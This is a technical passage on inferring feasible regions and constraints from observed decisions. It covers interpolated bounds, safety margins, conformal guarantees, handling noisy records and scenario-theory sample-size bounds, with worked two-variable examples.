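A more direct way to control caution is to compute both bounds and choose how far to move from one to the other. For a convex set K and a direction u, the *support function* h(K, u) is the largest value of u·x in K. It measures how far the set extends in that direction. For a number t between 0 and 1, the interpolated region R(t) contains every option x that satisfies the following inequality in all directions:

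u·x ≤ (1 − t)·h(I, u) + t·h(O, u)

In the two-variable example, suppose the observer knows that the decisions maximized three different objectives, so that the outer set equals the true feasible set. The interpolated regions are then:

| t | Limits on each quantity | Minimum sum | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 1.5 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

When both sets are closed, bounded and convex, x belongs to R(t) exactly when x = (1 − t)y + tz for some y in the inner set and z in the outer set. With t fixed, this is a linear program, so a solver doesn't need to check every direction. For example, the option (0.5, 1) belongs to R(0.5) because it lies halfway between (1, 1) in the inner set and (0, 1) in the outer set.

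Every R(t) contains all the observed decisions and lies inside the outer set. If the outer set is consistent, so is every R(t), and the data give no basis for choosing one value of t over another.

The value of t is also not a probability. If the observer knows only that (2, 2) maximizes the sum, the outer set has an area of 7.5 and R(0.5) has an area of 4.125. An area of 2 within R(0.5) is infeasible, including the option (3, 0.5). With three known objectives, the same t admitted no infeasible options. A value of t that worked well on one problem may therefore be too permissive on another.

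Interpolation also needs suitable bounds. If the outer set is unbounded in some direction, so is R(t) for every t above 0. If excluding rejected options has made the outer set nonconvex, R(t) may include some of them. The analyst can prevent this by first adding, for each rejected option, a flat boundary that separates it from the hull.

### Safety margins and simpler controls

A common alternative is to fit a region and then tighten each constraint from a·x ≥ b to a·x ≥ b + δ. The margin δ is easy to explain, but it moves every boundary by the same amount, however well the data determine its position. In the example, tightening x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.5 excludes the observed decision (2, 2) but still admits the infeasible option (3, 0.5). The planner can at least avoid excluding (2, 2) by still accepting everything in the inner set.

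A margin can also extend outward from the hull, as in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*. Extending the example's inner square by 0.5 in each coordinate admits (0.5, 1), but also (2.5, 2.5), which is certainly infeasible. Intersecting the enlarged hull with the outer set removes such options.

Limiting the number of constraints is a cruder control. Adding x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≥ 1, x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2 to the example one at a time reduces the area from 7.5 to 4.5, 2, 1.5 and finally 1, so fewer constraints give a larger, less cautious region. The usual convention in robotics also favors larger regions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the goal as inferring the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behavior, which means forbidding as little as possible.

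When the constraint is a predictive model, Maragno and colleagues train several models, each on a different random sample of the data, and accept a decision only if at most a share α of them predict a violation. In the food-basket problem, they used 25 decision trees. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0 improved the true palatability of the chosen baskets by 11.3 percent and raised their cost by 2.5 percent. The trees had predicted a 20.8 percent improvement, so a planner who relied on the predictions would have overestimated the benefit of the stricter limit.

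Some methods control caution through penalties. Öztekin and colleagues let the optimizer violate the learned constraint but penalize violations. A larger penalty makes the solution more cautious.

Zhang and colleagues train their neural network with several such controls. One is the margin by which simulated high-reward trajectories must count as unsafe. Another is a penalty for placing demonstrated states far inside the safe region, which pulls the boundary toward the demonstrations. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot, their method violated the constraint in 2.8 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 for an earlier method, while the reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. However, users have to set the loss weights separately for each environment, and a weight doesn't correspond to any particular rate of violations.

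### Setting an acceptable rate of violations

Several recent methods let users state the control as a rate or a confidence level. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025), the user sets α, the highest acceptable chance that a chosen option is infeasible. One model predicts an outcome, and another predicts the size of the first model's error. Data held back from training are then used to calculate how much to multiply the predicted error so that the resulting interval is wide enough. The optimizer accepts an option only if the whole interval meets the requirement, so the margin is larger where predictions are less reliable.

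They tested this on the design of a chemical reactor that had to produce at least 50 units of product. With α set to 10 percent, at least 90 percent of the designs met the requirement, whichever of four types of model they used. Optimizing with a single model and no margin fell short every time. The extra reliability worsened the objective by about 7 percent on average compared with the voting method. The guarantee assumes that passing the optimizer's test doesn't change the chance that an interval is correct. This assumption needs checking in each application, because an optimizer tends to pick options that look better than they are due to the model's errors.

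For demonstrations, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. It also indicates whether the user has enough demonstrations for that level. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) looks for the smallest safety margin that meets a chosen violation level and confidence.

A rate of violations treats a slight excess and a disaster alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, therefore use two budgets, one for how often violations occur and one for their average severity. In their setting, the controller knows the limit but not how the system will respond to its actions. It keeps a margin for prediction errors and adjusts it after every step, using a signal L:

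- **L = 0** if the prediction error was within the margin
- **L = 1** if the error exceeded the margin but the system stayed within the limit
- **L = 1 + βc** if the error exceeded the margin and the system broke the limit with severity c, on a scale from 0 to 1

The margin is based on past errors, and the controller changes the share of them that the margin may leave uncovered by an amount proportional to α − L. Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 4. A violation with severity 0.5 gives L = 3, so the controller lowers this share about three times as much as after a harmless error. With β = 0, it would respond to both equally. In the experiments, violations were less frequent and less harmful than with the standard method, which ignores severity.

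### Weighing the two kinds of error

If the planner has a probability that each option is feasible, the losses from the two possible errors determine when to accept it. A later section explains how to obtain such probabilities. Let p be the probability that an option is feasible, L₁ the loss from accepting an infeasible option and L₂ the loss from rejecting a feasible one. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)L₁, and rejecting has an expected loss of pL₂. Accepting is therefore better when:

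p > L₁/(L₁ + L₂)

With L₁ = 9 and L₂ = 1, the threshold is 0.9. If the assumptions behind the bounds hold, p is 1 in the inner set and 0 outside the outer set, so the rule matters only in the undecided region. As L₁ grows relative to L₂, the threshold approaches 1 and the planner accepts little beyond the inner set.

L₂ usually varies from option to option, because rejecting a feasible option leads to a greater loss when the best alternative is much worse. If the loss from accepting an infeasible option is 9, an undecided option that would improve on the best certain one by 0.5 is worth accepting only if its probability of being feasible is above about 0.95. For an improvement of 3, the threshold is 0.75.

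For a robot, the rule should apply to the whole route. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) explains how judging whole trajectories can be too strict or too lenient. Some methods multiply the safety probabilities of all the steps, so a single unfamiliar step can make a trajectory look unsafe. High rewards can also make a trajectory attractive even though it passes through states whose safety is uncertain. The paper's algorithm evaluates individual steps and limits the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states, using the closest demonstrated state as a benchmark.

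Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are when they depend on the same hidden limit. Suppose a route crosses 100 states that are all safe if a certain limit is above 3 and all unsafe otherwise, and the probability that the limit is above 3 is 0.9. The whole route is then safe with a probability of 0.9, but multiplying the 100 probabilities gives about 0.00003.

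Multiplying the cells' probabilities can also overestimate the probability that a route is safe. On the grid with the U-shaped obstacle, if the three remaining unsafe sets are equally likely, each of the two undecided cells is safe with probability 1/3, and the product is 1/9. But the two cells can't both be safe, so the true probability that a route through both is safe is 0.

### Who should set the control

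The people who bear the consequences should have a say in how cautious the region is. An oncologist can judge how many unnecessary revisions are worth making to avoid one unacceptable plan, but can't be expected to choose t or the weights for training a neural network. The analyst should translate the oncologist's answer into a setting. The two losses may also fall on different people. The owner of a fast robot arm benefits from shorter routes, while a bystander bears the risk of injury, so the owner shouldn't set the threshold alone.

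Maragno and colleagues likewise found no single best setting for their food baskets, because the choice depends on the stakes and on how quickly the planner needs an answer. In their chemotherapy study, they note that some groups of patients may have no regimen inside the hull that meets the toxicity limits. They suggest finding out which limits would have to change and asking clinicians whether those changes are appropriate. Where possible, the planner should agree on the setting before seeing the recommendations, to avoid the temptation to relax it until a favored option passes.

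### Testing sensitivity to the control

Disagreements about t don't always affect the decision. For a linear objective, the best value in R(t) is (1 − t) times the best value in the inner set plus t times the best value in the outer set, so solving the problem on those two sets gives the best value for every t. In the example with three known objectives, the maximum of x₁ is 2 in both sets, so t makes no difference. The minimum of x₁ is 1 in the inner set and 0 in the outer set, so the minimum in R(t) is 1 − t. If the planner adds constraints, this shortcut no longer applies, and the planner has to solve the problem for several values of t.

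Under the loss rule, the decision changes when the loss from a wrong acceptance is p/(1 − p) times the loss from a wrong rejection. An option with a 95 percent chance of being feasible is therefore worth accepting unless a wrong acceptance is at least 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. People who can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it is well below 19. The probability needs as much scrutiny as the ratio, because lowering it to 85 percent reduces the threshold to about 5.7.

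The analyst can hold some accepted decisions back from the fit and use them to check how often each setting rejects feasible options. On that measure alone, the outer set always does at least as well as any smaller region. To measure how often a setting accepts infeasible options, the analyst needs an expert to judge undecided options. The most useful ones to ask about are those that some of the settings under discussion accept and others reject.

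## Handling noisy decisions that violate the true constraints

Both bounds have so far assumed clean records, in which every accepted decision is feasible and every supposed optimum is the best option available. A single bad record can put infeasible options in the inner set or remove feasible ones from the outer set. If the observer knows how large the errors can be, a general repair is to loosen each test just enough that the true constraints still pass it. This makes the bounds valid again but enlarges the undecided region.

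### Four faults and the bounds they corrupt

In the two-variable example, suppose a sensor records the decision (2, 1) as (2.4, 1). The area of the convex hull grows from 1 to 1.2. The added triangle lies beyond the hidden limit x₁ ≤ 2, so one sixth of the "certainly feasible" set is infeasible. The error can't be detected from the data, because (2.4, 1) satisfies the known constraints and has a smaller sum than (2, 2).

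Four faults can cause errors in the bounds:

| Fault | What happened | Inner set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The observer recorded a feasible decision inaccurately | May include infeasible options | May exclude feasible options |
| Real violation | The decision maker broke a limit | May include infeasible options | Stays valid if the decision was at least as good as the best feasible one |
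| Suboptimal choice | A better feasible option was available | Stays valid | May exclude feasible options |
| Wrong label | The observer confused accepted and rejected options | May include infeasible options | May exclude feasible options |

The table describes bounds built from hulls and half-spaces. When the constraint has a fixed form, any of these faults can corrupt both bounds.

The direction of a measurement error determines which bound fails. If the observer records (2, 2) as (2.4, 2), the hull extends outside the true set, but the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4.4 still contains every feasible option. If the observer records it as (1.8, 1.8), the hull stays inside the true set, but the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.6 excludes (2, 2).

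Wrong labels can distort the bounds more because the error can be any size. If the observer lists a rejected option at (3, 1) as accepted, the hull's area rises to 1.5, and a third of it is infeasible. If the observer lists an accepted option at (1.5, 0.5) as rejected, its exclusion region removes a feasible triangle of area 0.25 from the outer set.

### Shrinking the hull

Suppose each recorded decision d̃ᵢ lies within a distance ρ of the true decision dᵢ. Let H̃ be the hull of the recorded decisions and H the hull of the true ones. For any direction u of length 1, the error changes u·dᵢ by at most ρ, so the support functions satisfy:

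h(H̃, u) = maxᵢ u·d̃ᵢ ≤ maxᵢ u·dᵢ + ρ = h(H, u) + ρ

The observer can keep only the options x for which u·x ≤ h(H̃, u) − ρ in every direction u. Each of these options satisfies u·x ≤ h(H, u) for all u, so it lies in H and is feasible. In practice, this means moving every facet of the recorded hull inward by ρ.

The same repair works for real violations if no decision lies more than ρ outside the true feasible set. The proof uses the true feasible set in place of H.

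In the example, the sensor error added only 0.2 to the hull's area, but the repair with ρ = 0.4 removes more than 1.1, because the observer has to allow for an error of 0.4 in every record and every direction. The repaired set is a strip between x₂ = 1.4 and x₂ = 1.6 with an area of about 0.07.

The error bound alone doesn't justify a larger set. Every record might be 0.4 too far to the right, in which case the true hull is the recorded one shifted 0.4 to the left. The records could also all be off by 0.4 in any other direction, so only the options that lie in every shifted hull are certain to be feasible.

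The repaired set is empty if ρ exceeds the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the recorded hull (a radius of 0.5 in the example). A flat hull contains no such ball, so any error leaves no point that is certain to be feasible. Repeated measurements can help by averaging out random errors, but they don't correct a constant bias, such as a sensor that always reads 0.4 too high.

### Sampling error in demonstrated policies

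Estimating a policy's behavior from a limited number of trips also causes measurement error. CoCoRL, which builds a hull from drivers' policies, needs each policy's expected feature totals, but an observer can estimate them only by averaging over observed trips. Lindner and colleagues prove that with enough trips per driver, there is a probability of at least 1 − η that no policy in the hull of the estimates exceeds any limit by more than a chosen tolerance ε.

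The argument resembles the proof for the shrunken hull. The costs of a policy in the estimated hull are weighted averages of the drivers' estimated costs. Each driver's true costs are within the limits, so if the estimates overstate them by at most ε, the policy's costs exceed the limits by at most ε.

To find the number of trips m, suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, so the discounted total for a trip is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). For n limits and k drivers, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that it is enough to have:

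m ≥ ln(nk/η) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

The published theorem has d/(1 − γ), where d is the number of features, instead of 1/(1 − γ)². Its proof omits a square, so the number of trips the theorem gives can be too low.

With four limits, 200 drivers, a failure probability of 5 percent and a tolerance of 5 percent of the largest possible total, the formula requires about 1,940 trips per driver. Even this tolerance may be too generous, because for the collision limit in the driving experiment it would roughly double the permitted rate, from 5 to 10 percent of time steps. Reducing the tolerance to 1 percent would require 25 times as many trips.

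Lindner and colleagues suggest a *guaranteed hull* to ensure that, with high probability, policies stay fully within the limits. The observer draws a confidence region around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability. The guaranteed hull is the set of points that lie in every hull formed by choosing one point from each region.

If all the regions are balls of radius ρ, the guaranteed hull is the shrunken hull described above. It can be much larger when only some records are unreliable. In the two-variable example, suppose the observer knows that the record (2.4, 1) may be off by up to 0.4 and the other four are exact. The guaranteed hull then has an area of about 0.85 instead of 0.07.

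Efficient algorithms exist in two or three dimensions, but more features and drivers can require a lot of computation. The guaranteed hull can also be empty, especially if the observer has only one trip from each driver. Lindner and colleagues note that the observer then needs another assumption, such as that every individual trip is safe.

None of this helps if the drivers are unsafe. More trips give a more accurate estimate of a reckless driver's behavior, but that behavior still doesn't belong in the inner set. Lindner and colleagues list the assumption of safe demonstrations as one of their method's main limitations.

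### Loosening the half-spaces

The outer set needs a similar allowance. Suppose the recorded optimum x̃⁰ is within ρ of the option actually chosen, and the cost of that option was at most ε above the lowest feasible cost. Moving an option by ρ changes its linear cost by at most ρ‖c‖, where ‖c‖ is the length of the cost vector. Every feasible option x therefore satisfies:

c·x ≥ c·x̃⁰ − ρ‖c‖ − ε

In the example, ‖c‖ is √2. With ρ = 0.4 and no suboptimality, the limit on the sum rises from 4 to about 4.57, and the area of the outer set grows from 7.5 to about 9.9. Because the inner set also shrinks, the undecided area grows from 6.5 to about 9.8. If the decision maker may also have fallen short of the best possible sum by 0.2, the area of the outer set rises to about 10.9.

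The lowest recorded cost gives a valid half-space as long as at least one decision was within ε of optimal, even if the observer doesn't know which decision was best. With several known objectives, the consistency test for pairs of decisions needs the same allowances.

### The rule for nearly optimal demonstrations

For robots, researchers usually state the allowance as a percentage of the cost. If a demonstration's cost c may be up to 1 + δ times the optimum, every safe trajectory costs at least c/(1 + δ), so only trajectories that cost less than that are certainly unsafe. A trajectory that costs between c/(1 + δ) and c may be safe, because the demonstrator may have missed it.

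Chou and colleagues (2018) warn that the observer may learn little from this rule when δ is large. The problem is worst for local changes. In the earlier example, moving one waypoint shortened a path from 2.83 to 2, so the shortcut is certainly unsafe for any δ below about 0.41. If the same bend were in a path of length 20, the shortcut would shorten the path by only about 4 percent. With δ = 0.1, the shortcut would no longer count as evidence, even though changing a single waypoint is the best way to locate an unsafe state.

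To use the trajectories in between, Chou and colleagues assign them probabilities. They tested this with people who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. If a demonstration cost c, the researchers treated trajectories as follows:

- **Below 0.9c:** unsafe with probability 1
- **At a cost c′ between 0.9c and c:** unsafe with probability 1 − (c′ − 0.9c)/(0.1c)

A trajectory with cost 0.95c was therefore unsafe with probability 0.5. This scale is equivalent to assuming that the lowest safe cost is uniformly distributed between 0.9c and c, and counting a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost is below that value.

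The program then gives each grid cell a probability of being unsafe instead of a 0 or a 1. The probabilities must be zero along a demonstration. They must add up to at least p along a sampled trajectory that is unsafe with probability p, because an unsafe trajectory crosses at least one unsafe cell. Among the maps that meet these conditions, the program favors those in which neighboring cells have similar values.

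The error in the resulting map was higher than in any of the paper's other experiments. Chou and colleagues expected this because some trajectories may be mislabeled. They also state that the probabilities are not guaranteed to be conservative.

The earlier guarantee for certified cells still applies but is very loose here, because the cells may lie as far from the true obstacle as the car could travel in 19.1 seconds, the duration of the longest trajectory.

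### Why relaxed KKT conditions lose the proof

Methods based on the KKT conditions have no such rule. When demonstrations are only approximately optimal, Chou and colleagues (2020) still require them to be feasible under the learned constraints, but penalize violations of stationarity and complementary slackness, choosing the parameters that minimize the total penalty.

The proof that the bounds are valid requires the true parameters to be among the remaining candidates. With suboptimal demonstrations, the true parameters incur a penalty, which may be larger than the penalty for false parameters.

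Suppose the observer in the two-variable example knows that the hidden constraints have the form x₁ ≤ θ₁ and x₂ ≤ θ₂, and sees only the decision (1.9, 2). The true value θ₁ = 2 leaves a slack of 0.1 and gives a penalty of 0.1, while the false value θ₁ = 1.9 gives no penalty. The solver therefore returns 1.9, and the observer wrongly concludes that (1.95, 2) is infeasible.

The observer could restore the proof by keeping all parameters with a penalty of at most 0.1. In this linear example, the required tolerance equals the amount of the objective that the decision maker gave up. Chou and colleagues note that how suboptimality relates to violation of the KKT conditions is generally unknown for their demonstrations.

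How closely a path satisfies the optimality conditions is an unreliable measure of how close its cost is to the minimum. If a robot minimizes the sum of its squared step lengths, and a shaky hand moves one waypoint of a straight path sideways by 0.01, the cost rises by only 0.0002, but the gradient at that waypoint changes by 0.04. A smooth path around the wrong side of a building can satisfy the conditions exactly and still cost twice as much as the best route.

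The bounds may still be correct in practice, as they were for the robot bartender. In that test, suboptimal human demonstrations made the earlier sampling method less accurate, because it treated some safe trajectories with lower objective values as unsafe.

### Outliers without an error bound

A misplaced decimal point or a wrong label can produce an error of any size, so no reasonable value of ρ covers it. The observer may instead assume that at most q of the k accepted records are faulty, without knowing which ones, then compute the hull of every group of k − q records and keep only the options that lie in all of them. At least one group contains only correct records, so every remaining option is feasible.

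This rule works poorly with little data. In the example with (2.4, 1), if any one of the five records may be faulty, only a short line segment near (1.5, 1.5) remains certain. If the observer had two records of each corner decision and only one of the records of (2, 1) was wrong, the whole inner square would remain certain. Duplicate records, which add nothing to the hull when the data are clean, therefore help preserve it when some of the data may be wrong.

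A simpler approach is to delete the records that look most unusual. But an unusual decision may be correct, and it may be the only evidence for part of the feasible set. Deleting it then makes the hull smaller than necessary, and any undetected error still makes the hull wrong. A later section covers the probability guarantees that remain after deleting records.

Economists face the same problem with production sets. Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, explain that hulls are sensitive to outliers because they contain every data point. They describe two *partial frontiers* that don't. For a given level of output, these replace the smallest observed input with a less extreme benchmark:

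- **Order-m frontier:** the expected smallest input among m firms drawn at random from those that produce at least that much
- **Order-α frontier:** the input level that only a share 1 − α of those firms stay below

Suppose ten farms each produce 3 tons of wheat from 3 units of fertilizer, but the observer records one farm's input as 0.3. The free disposal hull then implies that 0.3 units are enough. The minimum is about 1.9 units under the order-m frontier with m = 5, and 3 units under the order-α frontier with α = 0.9. The true minimum is 2.25 units with the technology assumed in the earlier farm example, so the order-m frontier reduces the error but still includes infeasible plans. The order-α frontier excludes them here because only one record in ten was wrong.

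The analyst has to choose m or α. Simar and Wilson suggest trying several values of m, such as 25, 50 and 100, and calculating the percentage of firms outside the frontier for each. The analyst can aim for a fixed percentage, such as 5%, or look for the value of m at which the percentage starts to fall more slowly. The firms still outside the frontier then are potential outliers. However, a percentage chosen in advance leaves some firms outside even if every record is correct.

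Partial frontiers also have a statistical advantage. For a fixed m or α, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of firms, regardless of how many inputs and outputs there are. With the full frontier, the more inputs and outputs there are, the more slowly the error shrinks as firms are added.

### Penalties for decisions outside the region

An analyst who fits a region can also let some accepted decisions fall outside it, at a price. Suppose the analyst wants the lowest upper limit θ on x₁ but pays a penalty of w for each unit by which a recorded decision exceeds it:

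minimize θ + w Σ max(0, x₁ᵏ − θ)

In the example, the recorded values of x₁ are 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.4. A weight of 0.4 gives θ = 1.5, any weight between 0.5 and 1 gives the true limit of 2, and a weight of 2 gives 2.4. The weight determines how many records the region leaves out, much as α does for a partial frontier, but the right weight can't be determined from the data.

Ren and colleagues treat every decision as an attempt to optimize a known objective, and penalize it for missing the optimum as well as for lying outside the region. They propose two losses:

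- **Predictability loss:** the smallest distance that the recorded decision would have to move to become optimal under the learned constraints
- **Suboptimality loss:** the combined size of two separate amounts, the decision's distance from the learned region and the amount by which its cost exceeds the learned optimum

Suppose the learned limits are x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2, and the objective is to maximize the sum. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the losses are:

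| Recorded decision | Predictability loss | Suboptimality loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (2.4, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2.4, 1) | 1.08 | 0.72 |

For a decision outside the region, the predictability loss measures the distance to the best decision in the region, which may be much farther away than the nearest one. If an infeasible decision outperforms the learned optimum, as (2.4, 2) does, the suboptimality loss adds nothing beyond the decision's distance from the region. It also gives (2.4, 1) a lower loss than the feasible decision (2, 1), because the violation improves the objective.

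To make training manageable, Ren and colleagues build the region from a simple shape, such as a triangle or a box, which the method can stretch, rotate, project and move in ways that can depend on conditions such as electricity demand. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the shape and locating each decision within it. In a test where a perfect fit existed, a basic version of the algorithm reached an average predictability loss of 1.90 and a suboptimality loss of 0.03. A version that first allows small violations of the optimality conditions and then penalizes them increasingly reduced both losses below 0.001.

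They then used the simulated power network described earlier, with three power plants serving five regions. The observer knew the costs and demands but not the constraints. The method learned from 100 records and predicted the plants' output in 200 new cases. The starting shape was a simplex, which generalizes a triangle to more dimensions. All the models in the table minimized the predictability loss during training. The true suboptimality loss measures how far their predictions were from being feasible and optimal in the actual network:

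| Model | Predictability loss | True suboptimality loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with 3 corners | 3.20 | 0.83 | 569 seconds |
| Simplex with 6 corners | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1,160 seconds |
| Simplex with 9 corners | 1.58 | 0.69 | 592 seconds |
| Simplified convex version | 3.36 | 0.34 | 0.3 seconds |
| Learned quadratic cost, no constraints | 2.58 | 0.63 | 2.5 seconds |

The table only partly supports Ren and colleagues' conclusion that learning a quadratic cost is significantly worse than learning constraints. The larger simplexes predicted output better than the quadratic cost did, but the three-corner simplex did worse on both measures. The simplified version, which can only resize and move the starting shape, had the lowest true suboptimality loss and trained in under a second. A general-purpose solver given 30 minutes for each simplex model had predictability losses above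 6.

In the experiment described earlier, inferring the network's transmission lines took 23.5 seconds. An older method that checks all 1,024 combinations would take an estimated 45 minutes.

The training data in both power experiments contained no noise, so the prediction errors came from the choice of shapes and imperfect training. The results don't show how well the losses handle faulty records.

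Minimizing an average loss also doesn't produce an inner or outer set. An observer with an error bound can get both by testing candidate constraints with the predictability loss. If each recorded decision is within ρ of a truly optimal one, the true constraints have a loss of at most ρ on every record. The observer keeps every candidate that meets this bound, then takes the intersection of their feasible sets as the inner set and the union as the outer set. In the noise-free line experiment, ρ is zero, and both the true network with five lines and the recovered one with four pass the test, so any line that appears in only one of them is undecided.

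## Probability guarantees from sampled decisions

Scenario theory, which concerns solutions computed from random samples, can bound the violation probability, which is the probability that a future decision falls outside a feasible set estimated from past decisions. The bound holds for any distribution of decisions, provided the decisions are independent draws from it.

The bound doesn't show that the options inside the set are feasible. For example, the whole plane has a violation probability of zero because no decision can fall outside it, yet it contains every infeasible option. If the feasible set is convex and the data are clean, every option in the convex hull of the observed decisions is feasible. The probability bound then indicates how much of the decision maker's future behavior the hull covers.

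### The scenario approach

In the scenario approach, each of N observed decisions adds one constraint to the fitting problem: the estimated set must contain that decision. The observer then picks the best set that satisfies all N constraints. For the smallest upright box in two dimensions, the problem has four parameters:

minimize (u₁ − l₁) + (u₂ − l₂) subject to l₁ ≤ x₁ⁱ ≤ u₁ and l₂ ≤ x₂ⁱ ≤ u₂ for every decision i

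Only the outermost decisions affect the solution. A decision is a *support sample* if removing it changes the solution. The box has at most four support samples, because one decision is enough to fix the position of each side. More generally, a convex problem with d parameters and a unique solution has at most d support samples.

The guarantee involves two probabilities. The violation level ε is the largest acceptable chance that a new decision falls outside the fitted set. The confidence 1 − β is the minimum probability of drawing a sample whose fitted set meets that level. A sample can fail to do so because its N decisions may be unusually similar, which would produce a box that is much too small.

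Suppose the observer estimates one parameter, an upper limit on x₁, and sets it to the largest of the N observed values. If x₁ has a continuous distribution, this limit excludes more than a share ε of future decisions only if all N values lie in the lowest 1 − ε of the distribution, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extended this to d parameters. If V is the violation probability of the fitted set, then:

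P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions from N. The sum equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N flips of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

The proof is easiest when the problem always has exactly d support samples. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, present it in these steps:

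1. Fit the set to d of the decisions alone, and let V be its violation probability.
2. These d decisions are the support samples of the full problem exactly when the other N − d fall inside the set. Given V, this has probability (1 − V)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.
3. Exactly one of the C(N, d) possible groups is the support group, so C(N, d) times the average of (1 − V)ᴺ⁻ᵈ must equal 1.
4. This holds for every N of at least d, which is possible only if P(V ≤ v) = vᵈ.
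5. Adding up the cases with V > ε over all groups gives the binomial sum exactly.

The bound still holds for a problem that can have fewer support samples, such as the box when one decision sets two sides, but the actual probability may be better than the bound guarantees.

### Sample size for a box

Suppose the observer wants at most a 5 percent chance that a new decision falls outside the box, with 99.9 percent confidence. These requirements set ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, and here d = 4. The binomial sum is 0.00101 for 256 decisions and 0.00097 for 257, so the observer needs 257.

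Simpler formulas ask for more:

| Bound | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Binomial sum | 257 |
| N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) | 437 |
| C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ ≤ β | 572 |

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) uses the second formula to choose how many disturbances a controller must plan for. The third formula is an older bound that adds up the failure probabilities of all possible support groups.

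Greater confidence requires relatively few extra samples. Reducing β from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the required number from 257 to 418. Reducing ε from 5 percent to 1 percent, with β kept at one in a thousand, raises it from 257 to 1,302, about five times as many.

The box may nevertheless contain infeasible options. Suppose the decision maker in the two-variable example had the hidden limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, and the observer saw (1, 2) and (2, 1) among the decisions. The box would contain (2, 2), which is infeasible. Observing more decisions wouldn't expose the error, because the decision maker would never choose (2, 2) and the violation probability covers only actual decisions. The hull excludes (2, 2) because no weighted average of feasible decisions can have a sum above 3.

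### Counting support points after fitting a hull

A hull might have four vertices or four hundred, so it has no fixed number of parameters and the observer can't choose d in advance. The *wait-and-judge* approach solves the problem first and then counts the support samples. As *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) notes, this removes the need for an upper limit on their number.

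Sample compression justifies the approach. The hull of N decisions is also the hull of its k vertices, so those k decisions are a compressed version of the data. Consider any fixed group of k decisions whose hull has a violation probability above ε. The chance that the other N − k decisions all fall inside that hull is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N, k) groups of size k and N possible sizes below N. Giving each size an equal share of the failure probability β leads to:

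ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N·C(N, k))]^(1/(N − k))

For 1,000 decisions whose hull has 20 vertices, the violation probability is at most 10.6 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. This bound is pessimistic because adding up the groups counts many failures more than once. The bound in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) reduces the figure to under 5 percent. That bound requires a compression that doesn't change when the observer drops data outside the compressed set, and the vertices of a hull meet this condition. *Learning by Compression* (2026) shows that the ratio of vertices to decisions, k/N, here 2 percent, estimates this kind of risk once the observer adds a suitable margin.

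When decisions repeat, removing records one at a time can miss decisions that the hull depends on. If the observer has two identical records of each corner of a square, removing any single record leaves the hull unchanged, so this test finds no support samples even though the hull depends on four decisions. The count to use is the size of the smallest subset that reproduces the result, as Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) define it in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*.

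The same reasoning can apply to the version space instead of a single fitted set. *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for solution sets to uncertain variational inequalities* (Fabiani, Margellos and Goulart, 2020) bounds the chance that a new sample removes at least one member from a set of solutions. The bound requires a count of the samples that shape the set, but not a unique solution. In constraint inference, an observer could count the decisions needed to reproduce the version space. The formula for ε(k) then bounds the chance that one more decision would change the inner or outer set, if the decisions and any known objectives are independent draws from one source.

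Finding support samples can be slow for complicated models. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) notes that the standard test solves the problem again after removing each sample. The observer can instead hold back some decisions when estimating the set, then use them to test it. If 135 held-out decisions all fall inside the set, its violation probability is at most 5 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, however the observer built it. Using these decisions to enlarge the set would invalidate the test.

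### Efron's identity

A result that Bradley Efron published in 1965 gives the average violation probability of a hull directly. Draw n + 1 independent decisions and set one aside. It lies outside the hull of the other n exactly when it is a vertex of the hull of all n + 1. Every decision is equally likely to be the one set aside, so:

E[violation probability after n decisions] = E[number of vertices after n + 1 decisions] / (n + 1)

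*The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) gives this argument for uniformly distributed points, and *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) states the identity for any distribution. If decisions can repeat, the observer should count only those that lie outside the hull of all the others.

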